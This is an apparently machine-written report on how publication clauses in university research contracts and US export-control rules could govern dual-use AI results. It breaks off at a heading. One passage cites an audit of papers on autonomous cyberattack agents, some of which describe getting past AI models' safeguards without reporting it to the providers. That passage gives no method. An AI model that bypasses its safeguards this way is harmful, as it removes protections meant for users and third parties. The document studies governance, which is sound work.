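# Contract terms in university-industry AI research as a means of governing dual-use publication

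## Research contracts, academic freedom and hazardous AI results

A sponsored research agreement is a contract under which a company or agency pays a university for a defined research project. It sets the budget, who owns any inventions, and the terms on which the researchers may publish. Companies have long used the publication terms to protect patents and trade secrets. The same terms could also be used to govern dual-use AI results, which have legitimate uses but could help someone cause serious harm. For example, a university and a company could agree that someone will review each paper for such risks before publication. Whether that would work depends on how ordinary research contracts operate.

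### Who signs, and whom the contract binds

The parties to a research contract are the company and the university, and usually not the professor who will do the work. In Ohio State's *Template Sponsored Research Agreement* (2019), officials sign for the sponsor and the university, while the principal investigator (the professor in charge) signs lower down, under the words "read and understood". Professors cannot commit the university, because only officials with delegated authority can do so, according to the guidance in Ohio State's *Gift Agreement*.

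The contract still affects many people who never sign it. Ohio State's definition of "Researchers" covers the faculty, staff and students on the project, and the university may show them the sponsor's confidential information only after telling them of the duty to keep it secret. The Ohio Attorney General's *Master Sponsored Agreement*, a model contract for universities in the state, counts students as university employees. Ohio State must also write matching confidentiality duties into its subcontracts, but it need not do the same for publication review. A safety term added to this template would therefore not bind subcontractors unless the drafters extended it to them.

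Professors and students usually owe the company nothing directly. If one of them posts a paper too early, the company's claim is against the university, which must then deal with a professor under its employment rules or a student under its academic rules.

The Ohio State template gives a party in breach 30 days after written notice to fix the problem. If it fails, the other party may terminate the contract and seek any other remedy a court would grant. Termination can be immediate if the breach cannot be cured, as when a paper is already on the internet. The template also rules out claims for lost profits and other indirect damage, which probably make up most of what a company would suffer from early publication. The main sanction in practice is therefore the end of the funding. Either party can also leave on 90 days' notice without giving a reason, so a sponsor that dislikes where the results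 are heading need not allege a breach, although it must still pay costs already committed, including student support. The publication article survives termination, so the sponsor keeps its right to read drafts after its funding stops.

### Gifts, consultancies and second jobs

A company can also pay for research with a gift, which involves no contract of this kind. Boston University's *Gift or Sponsored Agreement?* defines a gift as an unconditional transfer that the donor cannot take back. The donor may name a purpose, such as cancer research, and may receive progress reports, but gets no chance to influence how the researchers conduct the work. Holmes (2019), an assistant dean at the University of Maryland, lists features that each mark an award as a sponsored project, and prepublication review is one of them. A company therefore cannot attach a prepublication safety review to a gift, at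 least under rules like Maryland's.

A consultancy is a private contract between the professor and the company. The University of Iowa and NC State's *Consulting FAQs* both tell faculty that the university is not a party to such agreements and that the professor alone carries the obligations. Iowa also warns that these agreements typically favour the company and can restrict what a professor publishes from university work. *R2B Contracts* (Anderson, Coblitz and colleagues, 2025), a guide to British and American practice, suggests consultancy or a commercial research contractor to companies that want total secrecy. The university therefore sees least of the work most likely to stay secret.

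Some professors hold a company job alongside the professorship. Under UT Austin's *External Appointments for Tenured Faculty*, a tenured professor can keep between 20% and 80% of a university post and spend the rest of the week with another employer, if the dean and provost approve and the professor signs a contract addendum. In computing this is common at some universities. UIDP, a membership body for universities and companies, reports such arrangements for 19 of 75 tenure-track faculty in the University of Washington's computer science school in *The Evolution and Impact of Joint Faculty Employment in University-Industry Collaborations* (2024). *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) notes that technology companies generally bind their scientists with non-disclosure agreements and require approval before they publish. A professor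 with two employers may therefore need permission to publish work done for the company but not work done for the university.

### Review, delay, confidentiality and approval

Four publication terms are easy to confuse, partly because one contract paragraph often contains several of them. The sample clauses below show how they differ.

| Term | Specimen clause | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
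| Review | The University shall send the Sponsor each manuscript thirty days before submission and shall consider the Sponsor's comments. | The researchers |
| Delay | If the Sponsor identifies a patentable invention in a manuscript, the University shall postpone submission by up to sixty days. | The researchers, after a wait |
| Confidentiality | The University shall remove from any publication the information that the Sponsor supplied and marked as confidential. | The sponsor, but only over its own information |
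| Approval | The University shall not publish any result of the project without the Sponsor's written consent. | The sponsor |

Ohio State's template contract gives the sponsor rights of review, delay and confidentiality, but no right of approval. The sponsor has 30 days to review a draft and may object only if it contains the sponsor's confidential information or discloses an invention the sponsor wants to patent. The sponsor can require the confidential material to be deleted, and can delay publication for up to 60 more days to allow a patent filing. A company scientist who noticed that a draft described a hazardous technique would therefore have no contractual basis for objecting, unless the parties had written an extra restriction into the project's statement of work. The template has a space for such restrictions, with a warning that any of them will end the project's exemption from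 US export controls.

Whether a confidentiality clause lets a sponsor block publication depends on how the contract defines confidential information. Ohio State separates "Research Results", the data, methods and findings that the university's researchers generate, from "Confidential Information", which is chiefly material that one side discloses to the other. If a company's draft contract counts results as confidential information, the company can use the secrecy clause to veto publication, even if the contract never mentions approval. Iowa guards against this in consulting agreements by refusing to let them treat findings related to a professor's university research as the company's secrets. Keeping results separate protects publication, but it also means that a properly drawn confidentiality clause cannot be used to hold back a dangerous finding that the university made itself, because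 that finding was never the sponsor's information.

According to Anderson and colleagues, universities usually let a sponsor review results before publication, delay publication for a limited time to file patents, and have its pre-existing confidential information removed. They say universities find it hard to accept a company veto or a very long delay, and that the law sometimes forbids such terms.

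### Academic freedom and the need to publish

Academic freedom is scholars' freedom to choose, conduct and publish research by professional standards, without outside control of their conclusions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Academic Freedom*, Levy (2026) finds that the concept's foundations are contested but its core practices are fairly settled. Under these practices, scholars may research, study and teach according to their own professional judgment, subject to their discipline's standards of method, and no one may impose an orthodoxy on their conclusions. Universities, departments and disciplines govern themselves in setting those standards.

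The best-known American formulation of academic freedom in research is the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, issued by the American Association of University Professors and an association of colleges. It states that academics should have "full freedom in research" and the same freedom to publish what they find, but that research for money should rest on an understanding with the university's authorities. It does not specify what that understanding may contain. The Canadian Association of University Teachers sets strict limits in its *Guiding Principles for University Collaborations* (2012), under which a sponsor may never change the content of a paper and may delay one for at most 60 days, with a compelling reason.

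A sponsor's veto is incompatible with all of these. A safety review is a harder case, because asking a researcher to leave code out of a paper does not dictate a conclusion, and on Levy's account a discipline may set standards for its own members. It therefore matters a great deal whether the reviewer is a panel of scholars or an employee of the sponsor.

Publication also matters for practical reasons, most of all to students. A doctoral thesis is normally a public document, and a student cannot graduate without submitting one. Anderson and colleagues report a common compromise in which the sponsor has no control over the thesis but the university library keeps it in a confidential section for one to three years. Under Ohio State's template, both sides agree to look for a plan that keeps the student on schedule if the review process threatens to delay graduation. Promotion for established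 academics depends on the number and quality of their publications, and in Britain universities are judged largely on published work in a periodic national assessment.

Publication delays can also have tax consequences. In *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976), the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) held that commercially sponsored research counts as public-interest science if the results are published promptly, allowing for the time needed to secure patents or copyrights. If the organisation withholds the results, or delays them well past that point to suit the sponsor's business, the project becomes an unrelated trade, outside the purposes that earn the tax exemption. The ruling dealt with commercial secrecy and did not address delays on safety grounds. A safety delay serves no business interest, which helps the university's case, but the ruling recognises only patents and copyrights as reasons to wait.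 A university planning a long safety hold would therefore be relying on an argument the IRS had not accepted in 1976.

English charity law is more flexible on this point. In *Research by Higher Education Institutions*, the Charity Commission expects universities to publish sponsored results, normally within six months of completing the work. The longer the delay, the more a university must do to show that it is reasonable. A university must also justify giving a sponsor early access to findings, because this is a private benefit. But when results are of limited interest, the Commission accepts that a university may restrict access to people with sufficient reason to study the material, provided it catalogues the material and makes its existence public. This resembles managed access, in which researchers publish a paper but give sensitive data, code or model weights only to vetted applicants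 under agreed conditions.

### Four kinds of hazardous AI result

Hazardous AI results differ in what a delay can do for them.

A single method can defeat the safeguards of many AI models at once, so that systems from several developers comply with requests they should refuse. A short delay in publication gives the developers time to repair their models, but only if someone tells them about the method, which often does not happen. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) audited 54 papers that introduced AI agents able to carry out cyberattacks on their own. Nine of the papers described getting around a model's safeguards, and none mentioned reporting this to the model's provider.

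The weights or training data of a biological design model pose a different problem. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and a model that proposes new proteins or genetic sequences may speed up medicine but might also help someone design something harmful. The risk lies more in these files than in the text of the paper. Holding everything back for 60 days achieves little, since the files are just as usable afterward. Restricting the files and publishing the rest at least addresses the main source of risk.

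An AI system may also find an attack on widely used encryption or software. Security researchers customarily handle such flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainers privately and publishes once they have had time to act. A software patch may take weeks, but replacing an encryption standard across the world's devices can take years, far longer than any publication delay modeled on those for patent filings.

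When there is evidence that a product is dangerous, by contrast, publication protects people. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recall that asbestos companies were among the first to notice the harm to lungs, that Exxon had good evidence of climate change in the late 1970s, and that neither industry disclosed what it knew. Their recent examples from technology are less settled. Staff at Meta have alleged that the company deleted evidence of risks to children, while Meta has replied that any deletions would have protected minors' privacy. Still, companies have a clear incentive to suppress such evidence, and one with power to hold back a paper "for safety" could use it on a paper about its own product. This is a reason to pair any such power with the rule CAUT proposes, which gives researchers an absolute right to disclose risks to the public.

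### Fast release, and no general duty of review

AI results spread quickly because researchers commonly post preprints, which are papers released before peer review, and often publish working code that readers can run without the skill to rebuild the method. Happe and Cito found 19 of their 54 papers on attack agents only by searching beyond the main index of published literature, which covers preprints poorly. Twenty-one of the 54 came with public code, and six more printed the prompts that drove the attack. Four withheld the code for security reasons or limited access to it. Dual-use risk came up in 57% of the papers and a concrete mitigation in only 15%. These figures miss any precautions the papers didn't report, and attack agents are an unusually risky area of AI research.

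Few rules require researchers to delay publishing hazardous AI results. In the United States, secrecy classification mainly covers information that the government produces or controls, export rules generally exempt research meant for open publication, and grant conditions bind only recipients. American courts are also very reluctant to let the government block publication in advance. Conferences have begun to impose some limits of their own. By 2026, six leading security venues had stated ethics requirements and reserved the right to reject papers that ignore them. But a conference cannot stop researchers from posting a rejected paper online, and the paper may have been public for months before referees see it.

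A research contract applies earlier than any of this, and it already provides for a review of the paper before release. But the reviewer normally works for the sponsor and checks it for the sponsor's intellectual property, on a schedule set by patent filing. Can a clause written to protect patents and trade secrets also protect the public from hazardous results?

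## The standard publication clause in university research contracts

Most university contracts follow the same sequence of review, deletion and delay for patent filing. They differ in how long a sponsor can delay a paper and what it may look for during review.

### One paper from draft to release

Suppose a company that makes network software pays a university group to train an AI model that finds bugs in code. The company supplies some of its unpublished bug reports, marked confidential. The contract follows the Ohio State template. The group finishes a paper and sends it to the company on 1 March 2027.

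The company has until 31 March to object. On 12 March its reviewer points out that a table in the paper quotes from the bug reports. The university must remove the quotations but can keep the group's own findings, such as which kinds of bug the model catches.

On 24 March the company's patent staff write that the group's training method looks patentable and that the company wants it protected. The university must now hold the paper for up to 60 days after the review period ends, until 30 May at the latest. The university files the application on 4 May, and the group posts the paper the next day. If the company had raised no objection by 31 March, the group could have posted the paper on 1 April.

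The patent application has to be filed before publication because an invention no longer counts as new once its makers have disclosed it, according to guidance in the UK government's *University and business collaboration agreements* (2018). The Ohio Attorney General's *Publication Rights* explains that the 90 days give the sponsor time to file, or to agree with the authors on wording that leaves the invention out. State universities may agree to modest extensions in special circumstances. A model clause in a National Academies guide allows longer, with 45 days for review and up to 75 more for the patent, but the delay ends as soon as someone files. Ohio State's template doesn't say that filing ends the delay, but its 60 days are a maximum, and a company would struggle to justify delaying publication for a patent application that had already been filed.

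Small differences in wording change these dates. In the Ohio Attorney General's master agreement, the 60 days run from the day the university receives the objection, so an objection received on 24 March would delay the paper until 23 May at most. Wright State University's *Sponsored Research Agreement*, which closely resembles that text, requires the university to redact the disputed information as well as delay the paper. It is unclear from the wording whether the university could publish a redacted version in the meantime.

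For AI researchers, when the review period starts may matter more than how long it lasts. Ohio State's sponsor must see a paper 30 days before publication or presentation. Under the master agreement, the sponsor must see it before the group submits it to a journal or any other third party. A group that finishes a conference paper the night before the deadline, as many do, can comply with Ohio State's rule but would struggle to comply with the master agreement. Even at Ohio State, the group risks letting referees read the sponsor's confidential information before the sponsor has had a chance to find it.

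### Time limits and permitted grounds

Other American universities mostly set limits close to Ohio's. The University of Michigan's *Guide and Term Sheet for Negotiating with ORSP*, written for companies dealing with its contracts office, summarizes the university's position as "Review, Not Approve". A sponsor gets at least 30 days to look for its confidential information and for patentable material, and the university can delay publication another 60 to 90 days for a patent filing. The university's *Openness in Research and Publications Restrictions* allows a delay of more than 180 days, or a right of approval for the sponsor, only with the agreement of the professor, department chair and dean, and then of the vice president for research.

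Harvard allows shorter delays, but for more reasons. Harvard University's *Policy on Publications* (2011) gives the sponsor 30 days, and another 30 when necessary, to look for patentable material or its own confidential information, check how the paper uses its name, or comment. The sponsor can require the deletion of information it supplied in confidence, but no other changes. Longer delays need approval from the Provost's office. The University of Cincinnati's rule in the Ohio Administrative Code (2005) also allows a delay for comments of any kind, provided the author does not have to follow them. The 2005 text allows 90 days, while another version in the Code allows 120.

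The University of Oregon's *Proprietary Research* (2022) gives a sponsor up to 60 days to comment and to check for its proprietary data. The university may take up to 90 days to protect inventions, but the total should not exceed 90 days. Oregon accepts no term that gives a sponsor a veto over publication. Arizona State University's *RSP 406* (2004, revised 2025) allows 30 days for review, and up to 90 days in total when a patent is possible.

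The Lambert toolkit is a set of British model contracts that universities and industry negotiated after companies complained that universities took too long to agree terms. Under the UK government's *Model Collaboration Agreement 1* (2018), the university gives 30, 60 or 90 days' notice of a paper, as the parties choose, and the company has 15 or 30 days to respond. The company can require a delay to protect intellectual property, for a number of months set in the contract. It can also stop the university from publishing confidential "background", meaning material the company brought to the project, if a patent or similar right could not protect it. Every model in the toolkit allows academic publication except agreement 5, under which the company owns the results and the university may not publish them. The UK government describes agreement 5 as more suited to contract research, and according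 to the toolkit's guidance, a company that wants those terms should expect to pay full market rates.

In European projects, the money usually comes from the European Union, and the other partners review papers before publication. Most projects under Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, need an agreement between the partners, and many start from DESCA's *Model Consortium Agreement for Horizon Europe* (2024). A partner that wants to publish must give the others 45 days' notice, and they have 30 days to object. They may object if the paper contains their confidential information, if it would damage the protection of their results or background, or if it would significantly harm their "legitimate interests" in either. An objection must include a precise request for changes and can delay the paper for at most 90 days. After that the authors may publish if they have addressed the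 objections, but the publication section doesn't name anyone to decide whether they have. A new version came out in March 2026. BayFOR, a Bavarian adviser on research funding, does not list publication among the main changes in its notice *DESCA 2.1 released* (2026).

The table counts delays from the day the sponsor or partner receives the draft. In every row the company also controls the confidential information it supplied.

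| Policy or model | Permitted grounds for review | Longest ordinary delay | Who has the final say on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio State | Sponsor's confidential information; patentable inventions | 90 days | The researchers |
| University of Michigan | Sponsor's confidential information; patentable inventions | 120 days, if the review takes 30 | The researchers, unless the vice president approves a restriction |
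| Harvard University | Patentable material; confidential information; use of name; general comment | 60 days | The researchers |
| University of Oregon | Proprietary data; intellectual property; general comment | 90 days | The researchers |
| Arizona State University | Confidential and proprietary information; possible patents | 90 days | The researchers, unless the university grants a waiver |
| Lambert agreement 1, from the UK government | Patent or similar protection; company's confidential background | Months, for the parties to fill in | The researchers |
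| DESCA | Protection of a partner's results or background; its legitimate interests; its confidential information | 120 days | The publishing partner, once it has addressed objections |

A delay on these terms does not keep a result secret. Harvard requires its contracts to leave researchers free to discuss results informally with students, collaborators and colleagues, by any means, even while a sponsor is reading the draft. In the bug-finding example, dozens of people could know how the training method works before the paper appears. That hardly matters to a company that will file a patent application within weeks, but it would matter a good deal if the delay were meant to keep a method away from attackers.

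Published policies are also only opening positions. According to Anderson and colleagues, some companies refuse a university's template and send a draft modelled on their contracts with commercial suppliers, sometimes including a veto over publications. The contracts office may object while the professor wants the deal done, and senior managers may not have the commercial experience to judge between them. The Lambert models' drafters expected the parties to choose an agreement and sign it without negotiating the wording, but this very rarely happens.

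### Confidential information as a hidden veto

Suppose the company in the bug-finding example had sent its own contract, and the university had checked only the publication clause. The clause looks normal, with a 30-day review and removal of the company's confidential information. But an earlier article on confidentiality covers everything "disclosed to or developed by" the university under the contract.

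The words "or developed by" make the group's own work the company's confidential information. When the company asks the university on 12 March to remove its confidential information, the request now covers the training method, the test scores and the conclusions. The group can publish the rest. The 60-day limit doesn't apply, because it governs patent delays. The material stays confidential for the term of the confidentiality article, which is three years in Ohio State's template, five at Michigan, and up to ten among the options in the Lambert model.

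This kind of drafting is common enough that UT System's *Publication Clause Checklist for Sponsored Research Agreements and Clinical Trial Agreements* has a question about it. The checklist, which University of Texas staff use on contracts from companies, also covers clauses that give the sponsor ownership of all the data, since an owner might claim the right to decide who sees them. In both cases, staff should add a cross-reference to the university's right to publish. Where a draft requires the sponsor's "approval" or "consent", they should change it to "review".

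Another defence is to make the publication right override the rest of the contract. The right applies "notwithstanding any other provision" in the Lambert agreement, and the Ohio master agreement opens its publication article with similar wording. A university can also limit confidential information by its source. Michigan protects only data that the sponsor provided, requires the sponsor to mark confidential material, and refuses to treat results as confidential. The National Academies model covers only information that one party gave the other and designated as confidential in writing. It also lets each side refuse confidential information that the project does not need, which reduces the risk of a later dispute over whether a finding came from the company.

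Ohio State's definition is broader than these because it also covers information that the university should reasonably have known to be confidential, so an unmarked document can count. The Lambert model's definition of a party's confidential information includes any results in which that party owns the intellectual property. This does no harm under agreement 1, where the university owns the results. If the parties gave ownership to the company and changed nothing else, the results would become the company's confidential information. The publication clause would still protect the authors, because it lets the company block only its background, which the contract defines to exclude results. However, someone editing either clause without reading the other could easily remove that protection.

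Even a careful definition leaves a problem when results depend on confidential inputs. If the bug-finding model works well only because of the company's bug reports, the authors may be unable to describe the training data in enough detail for others to check their claims. The paper is then much less useful, even though the company has vetoed nothing. Oregon addresses this by declining access to a sponsor's data if the conditions would prevent researchers from publishing their full findings, apart from the data themselves. The problem is probably worse in AI than in most fields, since training data so strongly influence what a model can do.

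### Why companies want control

UIDP's *Contract Accord 3* (2019) gives industry's reasons for wanting these rights, alongside the universities' view. The most basic reason is that research results may depend on information the company supplied in confidence and wants to keep out of print. Companies also worry that a paper published too early can destroy a patent, though the industry section acknowledges that a delay for filing is generally enough.

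Publication can also complicate a company's dealings with investors and regulators. An early paper may provoke a public reaction, and the company may want to add a "safe harbor" statement, which limits its liability for forward-looking claims. Companies also want papers to properly credit employees who contributed and not to name those who took no part. When an employee is a co-author, the company may ask to approve the paper or to edit the employee's part of it.

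Industry asks for the right to approve a publication only when its own staff are co-authors. Deleting material or delaying publication would meet most of its other concerns, and the safe harbor statement only has to be added to the paper. A general veto is therefore hard to justify by the reasons companies give. They also show that the ordinary clause was designed around the company's property, reputation and legal exposure, with little attention to harm to outsiders.

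The principles both sides endorse in the accord are fairly close to the American policies above. The company should have a limited time to review and comment, and should not be able to block a paper by failing to respond. Treating results as trade secrets is generally incompatible with the university's aim of publishing. Company and university researchers should also make no side agreements about the timing, review or content of papers. That last principle would apply even to a professor's well-meant private promise to a company that the group will hold back a dangerous detail. If the parties want such a promise, they have to put it in the contract, where the university can see it.

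### How often sponsors delay or suppress results

Contracts are mostly private, so the evidence on practice comes from surveys. *Delay and secrecy*, a 2011 working paper by Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole that appeared in a journal in 2015, reviews earlier surveys. Thursby and Thursby surveyed 112 firms that license university technology in 2007 and found publication delay clauses in 90% of the university contracts. Cohen and colleagues reported in 1998 that 53% of American research centres run jointly with industry let companies delay publication, and 35% let them delete information before publication. Goddard and Isabelle found in 2006 that 55% of 130 French public laboratories accepted delay clauses and 53% accepted clauses allowing a partner to suppress information.

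These figures count contract terms, not how often companies used them, and the right to delete is mostly the ordinary right described above. A 1996 survey by Blumenthal and colleagues is more worrying. It found that 58% of 210 life-science companies typically required academic researchers to keep information confidential for more than six months, which is longer than any of the American policies in the table allows without special approval. The comparison is rough because the companies may have counted secrecy about their own information as well as delays to papers.

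Czarnitzki and colleagues used a 2008 online survey of German academics with doctorates, at universities and at large public research organisations such as the Max Planck Society. Of 1,404 valid responses, 1,060 were usable. The survey asked whether outside funding had led to a delay in publishing, a partial ban or a complete ban. Among researchers with industry sponsors, 41% reported a partial or complete ban, against 7% of those with only other outside sponsors. After controlling for field, institution, seniority and other factors, they found that a 10% increase in the industry share of a researcher's outside funding raised the probability of some delay or secrecy by 4.4 percentage points. They describe this as a 17.4% increase for an average researcher, which implies a starting probability of about 25%.

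The gap between 41% and 7% is large enough that industry money seems likely to have some effect. Researchers who choose applied work might accept both company funding and secrecy. The study's correction for this self-selection assumes that age and gender affect whether researchers get outside funding but not whether they face restrictions. The data support this assumption, although an older professor might have more power to refuse a bad contract. The bigger problem is that a researcher who had to delete a sponsor's confidential table, as in the bug-finding example, could truthfully have reported a partial ban. The 41% therefore mixes routine deletions with real suppression, and respondents were not asked why the sponsor had imposed the restriction.

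Surveys of American life scientists show that much secrecy has little to do with contracts. Blumenthal (1997) concluded that withholding results was not widespread, but was more common among the most productive and entrepreneurial faculty. Blumenthal later led a survey of more than 1,800 life scientists at the 100 universities with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health. In it, 44% of geneticists and 32% of other life scientists reported withholding data, according to HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research*. These numbers are higher partly because the question was broader. According to ScienceBlog's *Studies examine withholding of scientific data among researchers, trainees* (2006), it also covered keeping unpublished information out of conversations and presentations, which many researchers do simply to stay ahead of rivals.

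Respondents who withheld data were more likely to have ties to industry beyond research funding. This could mean that companies have more influence through arrangements such as consultancies than through research contracts. These surveys are only a rough guide to AI, because they are at least eighteen years old and many cover the life sciences, where patents are especially valuable and a delay of a few months is easier to tolerate than in AI, which relies on preprints.

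### Public safety as a ground for review

Finally, suppose the company's reviewer notices on 12 March that the bug-finding model also finds serious flaws in other firms' products, and that the paper comes with code that would let anyone do the same. None of the policies or model contracts in the table lists public safety as a ground for the sponsor's review.

The closest thing to a dual-use provision is a remark in the universities' half of UIDP's accord. Some universities let a company approve publications, but only for a limited time and in special circumstances, which are rare but may involve national security or public health. Other universities never grant approval rights. The accord has no sample clause for such cases and does not identify who would decide whether a case qualifies.

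Harvard mentions safety as a reason to publish sooner. In a multi-site study, usually a clinical trial, one site may agree to wait up to about 18 months for the combined results, but Harvard wants its researchers to keep the right to publish earlier if they need to alert the public to an urgent health or safety problem.

Oregon comes closest to a safety exception. Its ban on sponsor restrictions has several pre-approved exceptions, including restrictions that protect human subjects, endangered species or a people's cultural property. Endangered species are presumably included because poachers could use a paper to find them. So a university that refuses sponsor vetoes on principle already accepts that publishing some details can harm outsiders. Hazardous technical results are not on the list, so a restriction on them would have to go to a committee made up mostly of faculty. The committee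 would consider whether the research still had substantial public benefit, whether students could still graduate on time, and whether the restriction would close off an area of inquiry to other researchers at the university. The vice president for research would make the final decision. These are sensible questions for a safety review, but the committee examines restrictions that a sponsor proposes for a project, and has no role in judging a finished paper that turns out to be dangerous.

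DESCA's "legitimate interests" ground might cover the case if the flaws were in the objecting company's own software. But the company would then be protecting itself, and it could use the same ground against a paper that embarrassed it by exposing a fault its customers ought to know about. If the flaws were in other firms' products, the company would have no obvious basis for objecting.

Under the Harvard and Cincinnati rules, the company could at least raise the danger as a comment. The authors would receive it before release, and a responsible group would probably listen. But they could ignore it, and the company could not extend the wait. A university could add safety to the clause as another ground for objection, but according to the Ohio Attorney General, the research would then probably lose its exemption from US export controls.

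## The US export-control exemption for fundamental research

Suppose that, as a precaution, the company in the bug-finding example wants its contract to require the university to get the company's written approval before releasing any result that could help someone cause serious harm. This term would change the project's status under US export law from the day the university signed, before anyone had found anything dangerous. It could also limit what the group may show a doctoral student from abroad.

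The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial goods, software and technology, including items that also have military uses. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover mainly military items. Both sets of regulations cover information as well as equipment.

Under the EAR, anyone who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. This is called a deemed export. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons, but most students on visas are. A professor who sketches a controlled manufacturing process on a whiteboard for such a student makes a deemed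 export, which may require a licence.

According to UIDP's *Contract Accord 7* (2019), the fundamental research exclusion generally lets universities put foreign students and staff on a project without a licence if the results will be public. The accord describes freedom to publish as a requirement for keeping the exclusion, so a publication clause can affect who may work in the laboratory.

### The conditions in section 734.8

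The EAR version of the exclusion is 15 CFR 734.8. The text in force in August 2026, printed in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, dates from June 2016. Technology or software falls outside the EAR if it arises during, or results from, fundamental research and is "intended to be published".

Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people in the field ordinarily publish and share broadly. Research does not qualify if the researchers have accepted restrictions on it for proprietary or national security reasons. Applied work for a company can qualify, and so can work on a dangerous subject, because the definition does not mention hazard.

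Results are "intended to be published" only "to the extent that the researchers are free to publish" them without restriction, which is narrower than the phrase's ordinary meaning. A group that hopes to publish but needs someone's permission does not meet this condition. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirm that research intended for publication qualifies whether or not a journal ever accepts it.

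The section then lists the kinds of prepublication review that leave the exclusion intact. A review may check "solely" that publication would not compromise patent rights, if it causes no more than a temporary delay. A sponsor may also review a paper solely to ensure it does not inadvertently reveal proprietary information the sponsor supplied. The remaining category lets federal agencies and federally funded research centres run review systems for their own scientists, so it does not help a university with a private sponsor.

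Ohio State's standard clause fits the first two categories closely. Universities have a strong reason to keep it that way.

The exclusion covers only the results of the research. If the company in the example gives the group controlled technology, that technology stays controlled, however open the project is. The exclusion also doesn't cover prototypes and other physical products, according to *Research Security Regulations* (2025), guidance from COGR, an association of American research universities.

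### Why a sponsor's safety review does not fit

Section 734.8 does not list a private sponsor's safety review, and the word "solely" makes it hard to add a safety purpose to a review that is listed. Suppose the company already has 30 days to read each paper for patents and confidential information, and the parties add "or a risk of serious harm" to the permitted grounds. Even if the same employee reads the manuscript in the same 30 days, the review now has a purpose that section 734.8 does not list, and the company can hold back a paper for that purpose.

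A lawyer for the company might reply that research stops counting as fundamental only when researchers accept restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons, and that public safety is neither. I would not rely on this argument, and neither would a cautious university.

The condition that researchers be free to publish applies whatever the reason for a restriction. The US government also regards many of the relevant hazards, such as tools for breaking into computer systems, as matters of national security.

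The answer is less clear if the sponsor may only comment, as at Harvard and Cincinnati, because researchers can still publish once the review period ends. Stony Brook University's guide for researchers, *Fundamental Research*, warns about terms that let a sponsor approve, deny, substantially restrict or indefinitely delay publication, but says some sponsor reviews do no damage. If "solely" is read literally, it is doubtful that the exemption allows even a wait for safety comments. The risk is probably small if the comments arrive within the sponsor's existing patent-review period, and larger if the contract adds a separate wait.

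Restrictions can count even if the university has not signed them, because the definition refers to restrictions that "the researchers" have accepted. The private side agreements that UIDP discourages could therefore make a project lose its exemption without the contracts office knowing.

### Withholding results, and getting the exemption back

Results under a restriction qualify for the exemption again once the restriction expires or the parties remove it. A paper held for a 60-day safety delay would therefore be exempt from day 61. The exemption would not cover earlier disclosures to foreign members of the group, who would have seen the results while the restriction still applied.

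Researchers can also lose the exemption with no sponsor involved. If a researcher, university or company decides to keep technology or software from the results restricted or proprietary, that material becomes subject to the EAR. BIS counts material as published when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, so a group that uses managed access, posting its paper but giving the code only to vetted applicants, has published only the paper. The paper stays exempt, but the code is subject to the EAR, and sending it to an approved applicant in another country is an export.

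A group that posts everything does not have this problem, which is a drawback for anyone who wants researchers to be careful. Under the same regulations, BIS can keep controlling dangerous material after publication. Some encryption software remains subject to the EAR even when public, and so do files posted online that a computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun or its frame. BIS has no equivalent rule for hazardous AI code.

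The exemption treats review by the US government more favorably than review by a company. If researchers voluntarily submit their work to government prepublication review, it counts as intended for publication when they release it in line with the review and any resulting controls. Government-funded research under specific national security controls also qualifies once the researchers have satisfied the controls and are free to publish. A contract could therefore require researchers to submit worrying papers to a federal agency instead of the sponsor. It is unclear whether a review required by contract would still be voluntary, and the wording of the exemption does not settle the status of the results during the review.

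| Arrangement | Are the results exempt under section 734.8? |
|---|---|
| Sponsor reads for patents, with a temporary delay | Yes |
| Sponsor reads for proprietary information it supplied | Yes |
| Sponsor may comment on safety, but the authors decide | Probably |
| Sponsor may delay release on safety grounds | Not until the delay ends |
| Sponsor may refuse release on safety grounds | Not until the sponsor agrees |
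| Authors volunteer for US government review | Yes, when they release in line with it |
| Authors publish the paper and restrict the code | The paper is, the code is not |

### The 1985 directive behind the rule

The exclusion goes back to National Security Decision Directive 189, which the Reagan administration issued in September 1985. The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied work in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share. UIDP's accord quotes the directive's central policy, that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Where national security required control over federally funded university research, the government was to classify it. Otherwise, the government could not restrict how researchers carried out or reported the work unless a statute allowed it.

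The policy offered a choice between formal secrecy and openness. It left little room for an unclassified result that someone should review before release, which is how most people would describe a hazardous AI paper. The directive concerned federal money and federal restrictions, so it does not forbid a company to ask for a safety review, but the export rules that grew out of it make no provision for one.

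A Defense Department memorandum of May 2010 reaffirmed the policy and applied it to subcontracts. Except in extremely rare cases, the department was not to structure unclassified awards for fundamental research in ways that made them subject to export controls, publication restrictions or limits on foreign researchers. A company that holds a federal contract can still pass restrictions in its terms down to a university. UIDP advises companies to raise this with the agency before accepting the award, while the terms can still be changed.

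### The stricter rule for military technology

The ITAR exclusion is in 22 CFR 120.34, *Public domain*. It covers only research at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, whereas the EAR exclusion can also cover research at companies. University research loses the ITAR exclusion if "the University or its researchers accept other restrictions on publication". Section 120.34 does not list permitted reviews as section 734.8 of the EAR does, so even a patent delay has less explicit support. A sponsor's right to veto publication on safety grounds would plainly be a restriction.

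The ITAR and the EAR also differ on results that are not yet public. Under the ITAR, unpublished results of fundamental research may not count as public domain unless the responsible government agency has approved their release, according to the University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*. Most university AI research is not designed specifically for military use and would fall under the EAR, if under either. But a project on missile guidance, for example, would have to meet the ITAR test.

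### A foreign student on the bug-finding project

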